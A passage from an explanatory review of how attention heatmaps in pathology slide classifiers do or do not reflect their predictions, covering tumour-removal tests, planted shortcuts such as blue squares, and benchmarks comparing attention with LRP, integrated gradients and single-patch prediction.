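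The method also has the same kind of risk as ZoomMIL, since it discards any tumour patch that looks too much like normal tissue before pooling. And it depends on the classifier treating patches separately. When Su and colleagues put the selection step in front of TransMIL, its AUC fell from 0.893 to 0.868, probably because the missing patches had provided context.

### Training attention against a counterfactual

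*CAR-MIL* trains a second attention branch alongside the usual one, with the same patch vectors and classifier. The second branch is trained to weaken the classifier's evidence for the correct answer as much as possible while keeping its raw scores close to those of the first. Doing this with small changes requires taking attention away from the patches that most support the answer. The paper shows that, in the two-class version, when the total change is limited, the most effective change concentrates on the patches where $a_k\,|s_k - S|$ is largest. Training the two branches together encourages the main branch to place its attention where it affects the prediction.

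*CAR-MIL* worked well on sets of handwritten digits, where the researchers knew which digits counted for and against each label. In one task, a set was positive if it contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. The AUPRC for finding supporting digits rose from 0.77 with standard attention to 0.86 with *CAR-MIL*. In a second task, it did not change. The gain was larger and more consistent for digits that counted against the label, which *CAR-MIL* finds using the second branch's map. Standard attention has no such map, so the researchers reversed its weights instead.

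On CAMELYON16 with UNI, the method recovered little additional tumour because standard attention already reached an AUPRC of 0.932. One version raised this to 0.948 and another lowered it to 0.917, while single runs varied by about 0.01. Results were mixed for models with more room to improve. The method raised DSMIL from 0.81 to 0.88, but TransMIL only from 0.28 to 0.33. It is also not designed for broad coverage. On a breast slide with an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, standard attention was spread widely over the annotated area, while *CAR-MIL* focused on smaller regions within it.

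The largest reported gain comes from the 2026 study that averaged its results by slide. It adds a branch that measures disagreement between patches, which is highest where tumour meets normal tissue, and trains it jointly with the attention network. On the same 49 slides, this raised the average AUC for ranking tumour patches above other patches by attention from 0.717 to 0.953. If further training runs confirm this, slide labels contain enough information to train a classifier whose attention covers most of the tumour, and standard training fails to use it.

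## What happens to the prediction when tissue is removed or added

A classifier can label a slide correctly and attend to its tumour even when its prediction does not depend on that tumour. To test whether it does depend on it, researchers remove the tumour, run the classifier again and check whether the prediction changes. This is easy with slide classifiers because their input is a collection of patch vectors rather than a single image.

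### Editing a slide patch by patch

Basic attention pooling accepts any number of patches in any order, so a researcher can remove a region by deleting its patch vectors from the slide's list, or transplant it by copying those vectors into another slide's list. The softmax then divides the attention among the patches now present, and the classifier computes a new prediction. The encoder processed each patch separately, so the remaining vectors contain no information from the deleted tissue.

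Kaczmarzyk and colleagues built a toolkit called HIPPO on this property. Users can choose which patches to remove or add by following an expert's outline, taking the patches with the most attention, or running a search for the patches with the largest effect. The search removes one patch, records the prediction, puts the patch back and goes on to the next. After trying them all, it permanently removes the patch whose absence changed the prediction most and starts again with the rest. On a slide with 10,000 patches, the first round alone takes 10,000 predictions, so the team sometimes removed patches in batches.

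The method suits models that ignore the order of the patches. In TransMIL and MambaMIL, deleting some patches also changes the vectors of the others, so the new prediction reflects both the deletion and the changed vectors.

### Necessary and sufficient tissue

Tissue is necessary if the prediction changes without it, and sufficient if it produces the prediction by itself. *GCE-MIL* turns these ideas into formulas. Let $f(X)$ be the prediction for the whole slide, $f(X_T)$ the prediction when only the patches in a set $T$ remain, and $f(X_{\neg T})$ the prediction when those patches are gone. With two tolerances $\delta_s$ and $\delta_n$ that the researcher chooses,

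$$T \text{ is sufficient if } |f(X_T) - f(X)| \le \delta_s, \qquad T \text{ is necessary if } |f(X_{\neg T}) - f(X)| \ge \delta_n.$$

The second formula ignores the direction of the change. In the earlier slide with one patch each of fat, tumour and stroma, removing the fat raised the probability of tumour from 65% to 95%. With a tolerance of 0.2, the fat would count as necessary for the tumour prediction, even though its presence lowered the probability of tumour. A removal test therefore has to report whether the probability rose or fell.

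For basic attention pooling with a linear classifier, the two tests are closely related. Let $A$ be the combined attention weight of the patches in $T$, $S_T$ the slide's score when only they remain, and $S_R$ its score when they are gone. Then

$$S = A\,S_T + (1-A)\,S_R.$$

The full slide's score is a weighted average of the two test results. In the three-patch example, $A = 0.3$, $S_T = 4$ and $S_R = -0.86$, so the slide's score is 0.6. An attention heatmap shows only $A$, while the tests measure $S_T$ and $S_R$. If both $S_T$ and $S_R$ are above zero, the tumour and the remaining tissue can each produce a positive answer alone, so the tumour is sufficient but not necessary for that answer.

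Such redundancy is common. *GCE-MIL* searched for small sufficient sets in BRACS, a collection of breast slides with seven diagnostic classes. A set of eight patches counted as sufficient if it preserved the predicted class and lowered that class's probability by at most 0.05. About 73% of the validation slides had at least two such sets with no patch in common, and half had three or more. Removing one set lowered the probability by only about 0.08 on average.

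The main test of attention in *GCE-MIL* covered nine kinds of classifier and nine datasets. Keeping only the patches with the most attention lowered the average performance score by 0.078, and removing them lowered it by 0.033. *GCE-MIL* concludes that these patches are neither sufficient nor necessary. However, keeping the same number of random patches lowered the score by 0.180, so the high-attention patches were more informative than random ones. The 0.033 drop after removing them could mean that the classifiers did not use them, or that other patches on the slide contained the same evidence. Researchers have to remove all the tumour to tell whether a classifier depends on it.

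The number of patches a classifier needs also depends on its training. *ReaMIL* trains a classifier to be confident on a small selection of patches. After this training, about eight patches are enough on average for the classifier to assign the correct lung cancer subtype a probability of 0.90. This figure is specific to a classifier trained for this purpose, so it doesn't show how many patches are needed for lung cancer slides in general.

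### Whether altered slides are a fair test

One objection is that a slide with its tumour cut out resembles nothing in the training data, so the classifier might respond to the strangeness of the input and not to the loss of the tumour. This problem is serious for ordinary image classifiers, where a researcher has to cover the region with something, such as a grey box. Training images of tissue contain no such boxes, so the network may behave erratically.

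Kaczmarzyk and colleagues reply that their method removes tumour patches without replacing them, so every remaining patch is real tissue with its original vector. A smaller number of patches isn't unusual either, because the number already varies widely between slides. The CAMELYON16 slides had 10,250 patches on average, with a standard deviation of 6,672. Each patch was 128 micrometres wide, twice the width of CLAM's at 40×. The average tumour covered about 12 square millimetres, or some 750 patches, so removing it usually leaves most of the slide.

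This answer works well for individual patches but only partly for whole slides. A lymph node without its tumour looks much like the normal nodes in the training set, so the removal test is sound. Keeping only the tumour is less natural, because a micrometastasis then becomes a "slide" of a few patches with no lymph node around it. Transplanted tumour comes from another patient, perhaps with different staining, and the tissue around it lacks the changes a growing tumour would cause. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues concede that their altered slides may not always be biologically plausible.

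*SCALE* avoids some of this by generating new tissue. It learns recurring visual patterns from 141 million patches, shifts a patch's vector towards a pattern typical of another diagnosis, and uses an image generator to draw the corresponding tissue. Six pathologists, who did not know which method had made each image, judged its images more plausible than those from the other methods in 91.7% of comparisons.

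The amount of tissue that had to change to shift the prediction varied widely. Making about 6% of a normal colon slide look like tumour brought the predicted probability of tumour close to 1. In a head and neck tumour without human papillomavirus, half of the patches had to be changed to look like tumour with the virus before the predicted probability of the virus passed 0.5. In all nine kinds of change, altering the patches with the most attention shifted the prediction at least as much as altering random ones, so attention is a useful guide to where a change would matter.

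*SCALE* guides its image generation with the same kind of patch vectors that the classifier takes as input, so part of the effect on the prediction may come from features that no pathologist could see. If adding generated tumour-like tissue changes the prediction for a normal slide to positive, the classifier can respond to tumour, but that doesn't prove that it relied on the tumour in a slide that was already positive.

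### Removing all the tumour

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested attention classifiers on the 129 CAMELYON16 test slides (80 normal, 22 with a macrometastasis and 27 with a micrometastasis). For each of several pathology encoders, they trained five classifiers and used the best one in their experiments. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of tumour slides called positive) and specificity (the share of tumour-free slides called negative). The best classifier based on UNI scored 1.00.

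The researchers chose this classifier based on its results on the test slides, and the five UNI classifiers averaged 0.982, so "perfect" slightly overstates its performance. The experiments also describe only one training run per encoder, and another run might behave differently.

To test whether the tumour was necessary for a positive prediction, researchers deleted every patch that touched an expert's tumour outline. A classifier that relied on tumour should then call all 49 slides negative. The UNI classifier called only 73% negative (its specificity) and still called 13 slides positive. Among the 22 slides with macrometastases, it called 59% negative and 9 slides positive. Specificity was 86% with Phikon, 88% with RetCCL, and 92% with CTransPath and Virchow2. The UNI classifier, which had the best test results, therefore depended least on the tumour.

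The researchers suspected that it was responding to changes in the tissue around the metastasis. They removed wider and wider margins along with the tumour and recorded the specificity each time:

| Extra margin removed | All 49 slides | 22 slides with macrometastases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 64 micrometres | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 128 micrometres | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 256 micrometres | 0.86 | 0.82 |
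| 1,024 micrometres | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The steady rise supports their suspicion. But even with a millimetre of surrounding tissue removed, the classifier labelled six slides positive, and it had labelled none of the 80 normal slides that way.

They then did the reverse, transplanting rings of tissue from around tumours into normal slides. One-millimetre-wide rings from 10 of the 49 tumour slides produced a positive answer, on average across the normal slides, with the UNI classifier, and rings from 5 did so with Phikon. When the rings began 256 micrometres outside the tumour outline, to avoid the tumour's edge, 7 slides still had this effect with UNI and 5 with Phikon. Surrounding tissue can therefore be enough for a positive answer, but for most slides it isn't.

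Another possible explanation is that some tumour was left unmarked. Litjens and colleagues warn that the outlines on some CAMELYON16 slides are incomplete, and a few tumour cells outside an outline would remain after the deletion. But the CTransPath and Virchow2 classifiers called only about four of the same edited slides positive. Overlooked tumour could still account for all 13 if the UNI classifier is better at detecting small remnants, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the tests below, it was the most sensitive classifier when researchers added increasing numbers of tumour patches, yet it often missed a single tumour patch that three other classifiers always detected.

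Using the surrounding tissue can be reasonable, because metastases can change the tissue around them, and on these slides such changes are a good sign that tumour is present. But a pathologist who sees red over a macrometastasis would reasonably assume that the diagnosis depends on it, and on 9 of these 22 slides it did not. Relying on the surrounding tissue could also cause false alarms in patients whose nodes show similar changes for another reason.

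### Adding tumour to normal slides

For the sufficiency tests, the researchers either deleted everything except the tumour or transplanted each of the 49 tumours into each of the 80 normal slides (3,920 combinations). They also added a single tumour patch from a slide with a macrometastasis to every normal slide. The table gives the sensitivity in each test. The fifth column counts the micrometastases that produced a positive result when averaged over the normal slides.

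| Encoder | Balanced accuracy, original slides | Only tumour left | Whole tumour added | Micrometastases detected, of 27 | One tumour patch added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 26 | 0.59 |
| Phikon | 0.955 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 25 | 1.00 |
| REMEDIS | 0.949 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 20 | 1.00 |
| CTransPath | 0.885 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 22 | 0.65 |
| RetCCL | 0.769 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 10 | 1.00 |

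Tumour tissue alone is usually enough for a positive prediction. Four of the five classifiers detected micrometastases better with only the tumour than with the original slide, and RetCCL detected twice as many. The normal tissue had caused them to miss small deposits, as fat did on slide test_066.

The UNI classifier was the exception, as it detected every micrometastasis on the original slides but missed one when only the tumour was left. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues conclude that other tissue alone had produced the original positive result. For a linear classifier, this follows from the formula above, because if $S$ is positive and $S_T$ is negative, $S_R$ must be positive.

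Most surprisingly, the last column shows that the UNI classifier missed the single patch on 33 of the 80 normal slides (41%) and the CTransPath classifier missed it on 28 (35%), while the other three never missed it. When the researchers deleted the tumour from the 49 tumour slides and then added the patch, UNI missed it on 51% and CTransPath on 65%. UNI had called 13 of these slides positive after the tumour was deleted but before the patch was added, so the patch changed its answer on only about 11.

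A single patch of tumour is a hard test because the classifiers had little chance to learn that so little tumour makes a slide positive. At 128 micrometres across, the patch is smaller than a micrometastasis and would count as isolated tumour cells, and the dataset's organisers had meant to leave out slides with nothing larger. A single patch also needs an even larger lead in raw attention score than the small tumours discussed earlier. To receive half of the attention among 10,250 others, it needs a lead of 9.2, compared with 6.5 for 16 equally scored patches.

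A single patch is also a poor basis for ranking encoders. RetCCL detected this patch every time, yet it missed more than a third of the whole tumours. On another slide, test_051, the researchers tested the 125 patches inside the tumour one at a time with UNI. Some produced a positive prediction, but many did not, so another patch would probably have given a different result from the one in the table.

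Adding between 1 and 64 randomly chosen tumour patches gives a more representative result. Sensitivity rose with the amount of tumour for every encoder and mostly levelled off at 16 patches. These cover 0.26 square millimetres, the area of a round deposit just under 0.6 mm across, which is well within the size range of micrometastases. UNI had the highest sensitivity in this test and RetCCL the lowest.

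Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also searched for the largest amount of tumour that a classifier could miss. They started with a slide whose tumour had been removed and put back one tumour patch at a time, always choosing the one that kept the predicted probability lowest, until the prediction turned positive. In some cases they could restore up to 1.5 square millimetres of tumour, about 90 patches, while the prediction stayed negative. Some of these patches contained fat as well as tumour, but most looked much like the patches that a classifier detected.

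The 1.5 square millimetres are a worst case because the search deliberately left out the most recognisable tumour patches. A real deposit of that area would be about 1.4 mm across and would include them. The finding still matters for anyone who takes a negative prediction as proof that the whole slide is free of tumour.

### Blue squares on the normal slides

In another experiment, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues planted a shortcut themselves, so they knew in advance what the classifier would rely on and didn't have to work it out, as researchers did in the experiments above. To imitate a laboratory where a pathologist marks certain slides with a blue pen, they encoded one plain blue patch with UNI, copied its vector 36 times to represent a square about 0.77 mm wide, and added the copies to every normal slide. They left the slides with metastases unchanged, so a classifier could separate the two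 groups by checking for blue, without learning anything about cancer.

The researchers trained an attention classifier on these slides, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 1.0 on the test set. On slides with metastases, its heatmap gave the tumour high attention and matched the pathologists' outlines, so the classifier was excellent by the usual checks. But when the researchers deleted all the tumour, the predictions did not change.

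They also ran the search on one positive slide, test_002. No patch had much effect on the blue-square classifier. The largest change from removing a patch was 0.02, and the effects were spread evenly over the tissue. In a classifier trained on the original slides with the same settings, the largest effect was 0.09, and the patches with large effects lay inside the tumour outline. Most patches had almost no effect on this classifier, so its median effect was about a thousand times smaller than the blue-square classifier's.

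An invented example shows how tumour can be hot on the heatmap but irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose every tissue patch has evidence of +3 for "tumour", whether or not it contains tumour, and every blue patch has −10. Suppose also that the raw attention scores are 0 for normal tissue, 4 for tumour and 8 for blue.

| Slide | Attention on tumour | Attention on blue | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
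| 1,000 tumour and 9,000 normal patches | 0.86 | – | +3.0 | Tumour |
| The same slide without its tumour | – | – | +3.0 | Tumour |
| 10,000 normal and 36 blue patches | – | 0.91 | −8.9 | Normal |
| 1,000 tumour, 9,000 normal and 36 blue patches | 0.32 | 0.63 | −5.2 | Normal |

This classifier predicts "tumour" unless it detects blue. On a positive slide, the prediction therefore depends on the absence of blue, which a heatmap can't show because it can only highlight what is on the slide. The attention weights must still sum to 1, so they fall on whatever tissue has the highest raw scores. The last row is the dangerous case, because if someone marked a cancerous slide in blue, this classifier would call it normal despite its 1,000 tumour patches.

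The paper doesn't establish why the real classifier attended to tumour, although nobody designed it to. Tumour patches occurred only on positive slides, so they may have gained attention early in training, as they normally would. Once the blue squares made the classifier confident, further training would have done little to reduce that attention.

This result is the strongest evidence against assuming that a classifier uses the tumour because its heatmap matches the tumour's outline. The heatmap highlighted tumour and the predictions were correct, but the classifier was not using the tumour. A pathologist checking the red areas would have found real cancer on many slides. A low agreement score is weaker evidence because the outlines or the threshold could be at fault, and when a heatmap highlights fat, the reader can at least see that something is wrong.

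The experiment is extreme in some ways, because the blue squares were identical and present on every normal slide, whereas real pen marks vary and appear on only some slides. The researchers also judged the heatmaps by eye and did not measure how well they matched the outlines. The experiment therefore can't show how often heatmaps mislead in this way.

### Shortcuts planted on the tumour slides

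Attention does better when the shortcut is something present on the slide. Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, also used CAMELYON16 but altered the slides that contained metastases instead of the normal ones. They either wrote "Clever Hans" across a patch, blurred the patch, or drew a red line on it like a pen mark. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. Their encoder was a ResNet-50 trained on pathology images.

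Two series of experiments increased the amount of the shortcut. In one, every tumour slide had alterations, and the share of altered patches on each slide grew. In the other, the share of altered slides grew, with about half of the patches altered on each. As the shortcut became more common, the classifiers' AUC generally rose on test slides with the same alterations, which confirmed that they were using it. Shortcuts on every tumour slide misled the classifiers more easily than shortcuts on only some slides, even when fewer patches were altered.

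To test the heatmaps, the researchers ran the classifier on each slide with and without its alterations. They kept only the slides whose predicted class changed, because they knew the alterations had affected the prediction on those slides. They counted the 20% of patches with the most attention as highlighted, and scored a heatmap as successful if altered patches were more common among the highlighted patches than on the slide as a whole.

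By this measure, attention heatmaps generally detected the shortcut, and more often as it became more common. When only a few slides had alterations, heatmaps detected the text much more often than the blur or the pen marks. Blurring greatly changed the attention weights, perhaps because the encoder can extract little useful information from a blurred patch.

However, the test was easy to pass. If a slide has 1,000 patches and half of them are altered, a heatmap passes when 101 of its 200 hottest patches are altered. A pathologist would hardly notice such a slight preference for altered patches. The results show that attention tends towards a shortcut that changes the answer, but not that a pathologist would recognise the shortcut from the heatmap.

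The results of the two planted-shortcut experiments are consistent. Albuquerque and colleagues looked for features that were present on the slides they examined and had pushed the answer towards "tumour". In the blue-square experiment, the misleading heatmaps came from positive slides, which had no blue on them. Heatmaps of the normal slides would probably have highlighted the squares, as in the third row of the invented table, where blue gets 91% of the attention. A developer looking for shortcuts should therefore inspect heatmaps for every class, including those of normal slides.

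Albuquerque and colleagues also tried removing a natural feature. Cell nuclei vary more in size on slides with metastases than on normal ones, because the nuclei of breast cancer cells are less uniform than those of lymphocytes. The researchers removed patches with large nuclei from the tumour slides until the two groups had similar variation, and trained new classifiers at several stages. The AUC fell further than when they removed the same number of patches at random, so the patches with large nuclei contained useful information. But the variation in nuclear size may not be what made the difference, because those patches are also likely to be tumour.

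### Shortcuts inside the tumour

Removing patches can't isolate shortcuts that are part of the tumour's appearance, unlike blue ink and blur, which occupy their own patches or at least visibly alter them. The University of Warwick describes a study of more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, in which models predicted molecular features of the tumour from slides. Many were accurate for the wrong reason. For example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability, a kind of genetic damage caused by faulty DNA repair. A model can learn the combined signs of both and use them to predict a BRAF mutation. Its predictions are then unreliable in patients who have one without the other. According to a reviewer's report published by Nature Biomedical Engineering (2026), the researchers trained CLAM, which uses attention,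 and SlideGraph, a graph-based model.

In such a case, a heatmap could highlight tumour and removing the tumour could change the answer, even though the classifier would not be detecting the mutation. The same patches contain signs of both the mutation and microsatellite instability, so deleting them removes both. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't resolve anything finer than a patch. Separating the two signals requires comparing patients, for example by measuring how well the model finds BRAF mutations among tumours that all have microsatellite instability.

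### Newer encoders

UNI, CTransPath and the other encoders in the first HIPPO experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and several have successors. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added the newer Virchow2 in a December 2025 revision. Its classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.959, and its specificity after the tumour was removed was 0.92, tied for the highest. So a newer encoder does not necessarily share UNI's reliance on surrounding tissue.

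Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these metastasis tests with UNI2, the direct successor to UNI, which gave the oddest results. The benchmark by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues removes patches from slides encoded with UNI2 and Virchow2, but it does so to compare attention with other kinds of heatmap. Results for one encoder are a weak guide to the next, since UNI and Phikon classifiers with similar test accuracy differed sharply on a single tumour patch. Anyone with the slides and outlines can repeat the removal test on a new classifier without retraining it.

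## How attention compares with other ways of making heatmaps

Removing the tumour from a slide can show that an attention heatmap misrepresents the prediction, but it doesn't produce a better heatmap. Like attention, several other methods score every patch, but they base the scores on the classifier's output. Most work on an already trained classifier, so a developer can change the heatmap without changing the diagnosis.

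### How the other methods score a patch

The simplest alternative is single-patch prediction, which runs the classifier on each patch as if it were a whole slide and records the predicted probability. In basic attention pooling, a lone patch always has a weight of 1, so only its evidence affects the prediction. The earlier example slide had one patch each of fat, tumour and stroma, with evidence of −1, +4 and 0. Their predicted probabilities of tumour are 0.27, 0.98 and 0.50, so the tumour is now the hottest patch and the fat the coldest.

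Scoring each patch by itself takes 10,000 predictions for a slide with 10,000 patches, but each is fast. The main drawback is that a patch gets the same score whatever else is on the slide. For the head and neck slide that the transformer of Hense and colleagues wrongly classified as HPV-negative, the slide score was close to 0, yet every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97 by itself. The classifier normally combined information from thousands of patches, so its output for one patch was almost no guide to its output for the slide.

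Integrated gradients instead measures how the output responds as the whole slide fades in. It multiplies all the patch vectors by a factor $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1, and adds up the gradients along the way. With $H$ for all the patch vectors and $f$ for the classifier's output, feature $d$ of patch $k$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_{kd} = h_{kd} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{kd}}(\alpha H)\, d\alpha.$$

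Adding up the scores of a patch's features gives the patch a single score, which is positive if the patch raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The scores of all patches sum to the difference between the output for the slide and the output for an input of zeros. Software approximates the integral in dozens of steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. Standard toolboxes include the method, and it needs no adjustment for different kinds of model. However, the steps use patch vectors scaled partway to zero, which don't correspond to any real tissue, so the classifier may respond to them oddly.

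Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the classifier's score for a class and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed, keeping the total the same. Hense and colleagues adapted it to slide classifiers under the name xMIL-LRP. At the attention layer, they treat the weights as fixed numbers. If feature $d$ of the slide vector has the share $R(z_d)$, patch $k$ receives

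$$R(h_{kd}) = \frac{a_k h_{kd}}{\sum_i a_i h_{id}}\, R(z_d).$$

For a linear classifier, $R(z_d)$ is $c_d z_d$. The denominator $z_d$ cancels, and the relevances of patch $k$'s features add up to $a_k\,(c^\top h_k)$, which is the patch's contribution to the score. LRP extends this way of dividing up the score to networks that have no simple formula for the contribution. It takes only one backward pass, but it is harder to implement than integrated gradients because every type of layer needs its own rule. It also holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out how each patch got its weight.

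Additive MIL changes the classifier instead, so that the slide's score is a sum of patch scores. With $g$ for the part that turns vectors into scores, the difference from ordinary attention pooling is:

$$\text{ordinary: } g\Big(\sum_k a_k h_k\Big), \qquad \text{additive: } \sum_k g(a_k h_k).$$

The heatmap is therefore exact, but it requires a new model, which may be less accurate. In *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*, the additive model detected lung tumours with an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.971 for attention pooling. This difference is about as large as the variation between runs. On the harder task of detecting TP53 gene mutations in breast cancer at 10×, the additive model's AUC was 0.624, compared with 0.711 for attention pooling.

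The same study tested a second additive model with a different attention layer. It detected lung tumours about equally well, at 0.963, but its maps marked only a small part of the tissue as supporting "tumour", while the first model's maps marked most patches. Each map was exact for its own classifier, so an exact map doesn't necessarily outline the tumour. No pathologist checked which model's maps were closer to the actual tumour.

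The last alternative, HIPPO, by Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, searches for patches that strongly affect the prediction by removing patches one by one. It measures the effects of the remaining patches again after each removal, so it can find patches that matter only once similar ones are gone. Ranking all 10,000 patches this way takes about 50 million predictions.

The next table shows the results of four of the methods on the three-patch slide. The last row shows how much the slide's score falls when each patch is removed.

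| Method | Fat | Tumour | Stroma | Extra work for 10,000 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
| Single-patch prediction | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 10,000 predictions from one patch each |
| LRP | −0.6 | +1.2 | 0.0 | One backward pass |
| Search, first round | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.1 | 10,000 predictions from 9,999 patches each |

All three alternatives rank the tumour highest and the fat lowest. LRP and the search also show that the fat counted against the answer, which neither attention nor a single-patch probability can show directly. An additive model with the same linear classifier would give the same values as LRP. Integrated gradients would too, if fading the vectors left the attention weights unchanged.

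### Patch flipping

On real slides these methods disagree, and a pathologist can't tell by looking which map is most faithful. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues compare them with a test called patch flipping, which needs no expert outlines. The test sorts a slide's patches by heatmap score and divides them into 100 groups. It removes the groups one at a time, hottest first, until none are left, and runs the classifier again after each removal. It then repeats the process on the full slide, coldest first.

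If the heatmap is faithful, the prediction should collapse early when the hottest patches go first and hold up for a long time when the coldest go first. With $p_m$ for the prediction after $m$ of $M$ steps, the area under each curve is

$$A = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=0}^{M} p_m,$$

and the heatmap's score is the area between the two curves, $A_{\text{coldest first}} - A_{\text{hottest first}}$. Its formal name is symmetric relevance gain.

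Suppose a slide has four patches and the classifier predicts tumour with a probability of 0.9. Removing one patch at a time gives these probabilities:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 0.425 |
| Coldest first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.35 | 0.838 |

The heatmap scores 0.838 − 0.425, or about 0.41. Reversing its ranking would give a score of −0.41, and random rankings would average zero. Both rows end at the same value because both end with an empty slide, for which the benchmark gives the classifier a vector of zeros.

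A heatmap can score worse than a random one. On the three-patch slide, attention ranks the fat first, and removing the fat raises the probability of tumour. The attention map scores −0.17, while the ranking shared by the other methods scores 0.46.

Patch flipping uses only the order of the patches, so a map that exaggerates the importance of its hottest patch a hundredfold gets the same score as one with the right proportions. The test also doesn't check whether a patch marked as counting against the answer does, except through its place in the order.

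### Sixty settings

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues applied this test to ten prediction tasks. Four were classification tasks: finding metastases in CAMELYON16, telling two types of lung cancer apart, detecting HPV in head and neck cancer, and detecting TP53 mutations in lung cancer. Two were regression tasks, in which the model used breast cancer slides to estimate either the activity of the gene AURKA or a score for homologous recombination deficiency (HRD), a defect in DNA repair. The other four involved predicting survival with breast, brain, kidney and colorectal cancer.

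For each task, they trained attention-pooling, transformer and Mamba models with both the UNI2 and the Virchow2 encoder, for 60 settings in total. They then made six heatmaps of every test slide, using attention, single-patch prediction, LRP, integrated gradients and two simpler gradient methods, and added a random ranking as a seventh method. On each slide, they ranked the seven methods by patch-flipping score, from 1 (highest) to 7 (lowest).

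Across all settings, single-patch prediction had a mean rank of 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention and the two simpler gradient methods had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. The gap between the two groups was large by the study's measure of effect size and appeared with both encoders. Attention often differed little from the random ranking. In the two settings the researchers describe in most detail (HRD with attention pooling and kidney cancer survival with a transformer), many attention heatmaps were no more faithful than random ones.

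Which methods ranked highest depended more on the type of model than on the encoder. Single-patch prediction did best for attention pooling and Mamba, and LRP did best for transformers, where information has moved between patches before the final score. However, ranks can exaggerate small differences. In the HRD setting, single-patch prediction had a mean rank of 1.5 and LRP 2.1, but the difference between their scores was negligible.

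Attention was more competitive with other methods in classification than in regression or survival prediction. This may be partly because attention doesn't show whether tissue raises or lowers the model's output. When a model detects metastases, much of the tissue that matters on a positive slide supports the same answer. When it predicts survival, some tissue raises the estimated risk and some lowers it, but an attention heatmap shows both in red. On one HRD slide, attention and LRP highlighted similar structures, but only LRP separated tissue that raised the estimate from tissue that lowered it, and both from irrelevant tissue.

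Some of the researchers have a stake in the outcome: two co-founded Aignostics, a company that develops AI for pathology, and a third works there. The group also developed xMIL-LRP, one of the methods compared. But single-patch prediction, which other researchers had proposed, performed best overall, and the code is public. A more serious problem is that the benchmark left out additive MIL. It also left out a search like HIPPO's, which would probably score well because it chooses patches by the effect of removing them.

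### Tumour detection as a special case

The benchmark's most relevant result for tumour detection is in its appendix. Each of the three leading methods differed significantly from attention in 58 of the 60 settings, and both exceptions were on CAMELYON16. In one attention-pooling setting, attention, integrated gradients and the two simpler gradient methods did not differ significantly from one another. In one Mamba setting, the same was true of attention, integrated gradients and one of the simpler methods. Neither tie included single-patch prediction, LRP or the random ranking. Attention therefore carried some information about these tumour predictions, and integrated gradients had no clear advantage over it.

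The group's 2024 study reports scores for CAMELYON16. Hense and colleagues used an older pathology encoder, CTransPath, and removed patches in one order only, from hottest to coldest. Their score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. They calculated it for slides that the classifier had labelled correctly.

| Heatmap | CAMELYON16, attention pooling | CAMELYON16, transformer | HPV, attention pooling | TP53, attention pooling |
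|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Single-patch prediction | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| xMIL-LRP | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

On CAMELYON16, attention heatmaps from the model with attention pooling were almost as good as heatmaps made with integrated gradients or single-patch prediction. On the HPV task, attention heatmaps were barely better than random. The advantage of xMIL-LRP was larger with the transformer than with attention pooling.

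The average of 0.65 probably combines two very different groups of slides. The standard deviation was 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.48 for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so nearly every slide must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. About 60% of the slides in CAMELYON16 are normal, and removing patches from a normal slide uncovers no tumour, so the classification may well stay "normal" to the end. If the normal slides are the ones that scored near 1, removing the hottest patches quickly changed the classification of most positive slides. That would fit the earlier suggestion that attention is most trustworthy when a few patches decide a positive result. Separate averages for positive and normal slides would show whether this is right, but the study reports only the combined average.

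### Checking heatmaps against gene activity

Patch flipping shows whether a heatmap reflects the model, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned any biology. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested that with spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many points across a tissue section. They looked at two genes, FASN and ERBB2, in four breast cancer slides from four patients.

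They divided each slide into regions of up to 100 patches, added up the gene's activity in each region, and trained a transformer to predict the total. The training totals did not show where in the region the activity was. They trained the model on three slides, drew heatmaps for the fourth, and compared each patch's score with its measured activity.

For FASN, the scores from single-patch prediction, LRP and integrated gradients had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of the four slides. On the remaining slide, single-patch prediction and integrated gradients had moderate correlations, and LRP failed. Correlations for ERBB2 were lower, at 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, about 0.3 on another and about 0.15 on the last. Attention consistently did worse than these methods for both genes.

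This is a better reference than a tumour outline, because it measures the quantity the model was predicting. But the comparison used only four slides, and the researchers chose genes that a model could predict well. The task also suits methods that score patches one by one, because the target was a sum over patches. Attention is at a disadvantage because a patch with very low gene activity can be as informative as one with very high activity, so it could deserve a high attention weight and still reduce the correlation.

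### Prognosis and missed mutations

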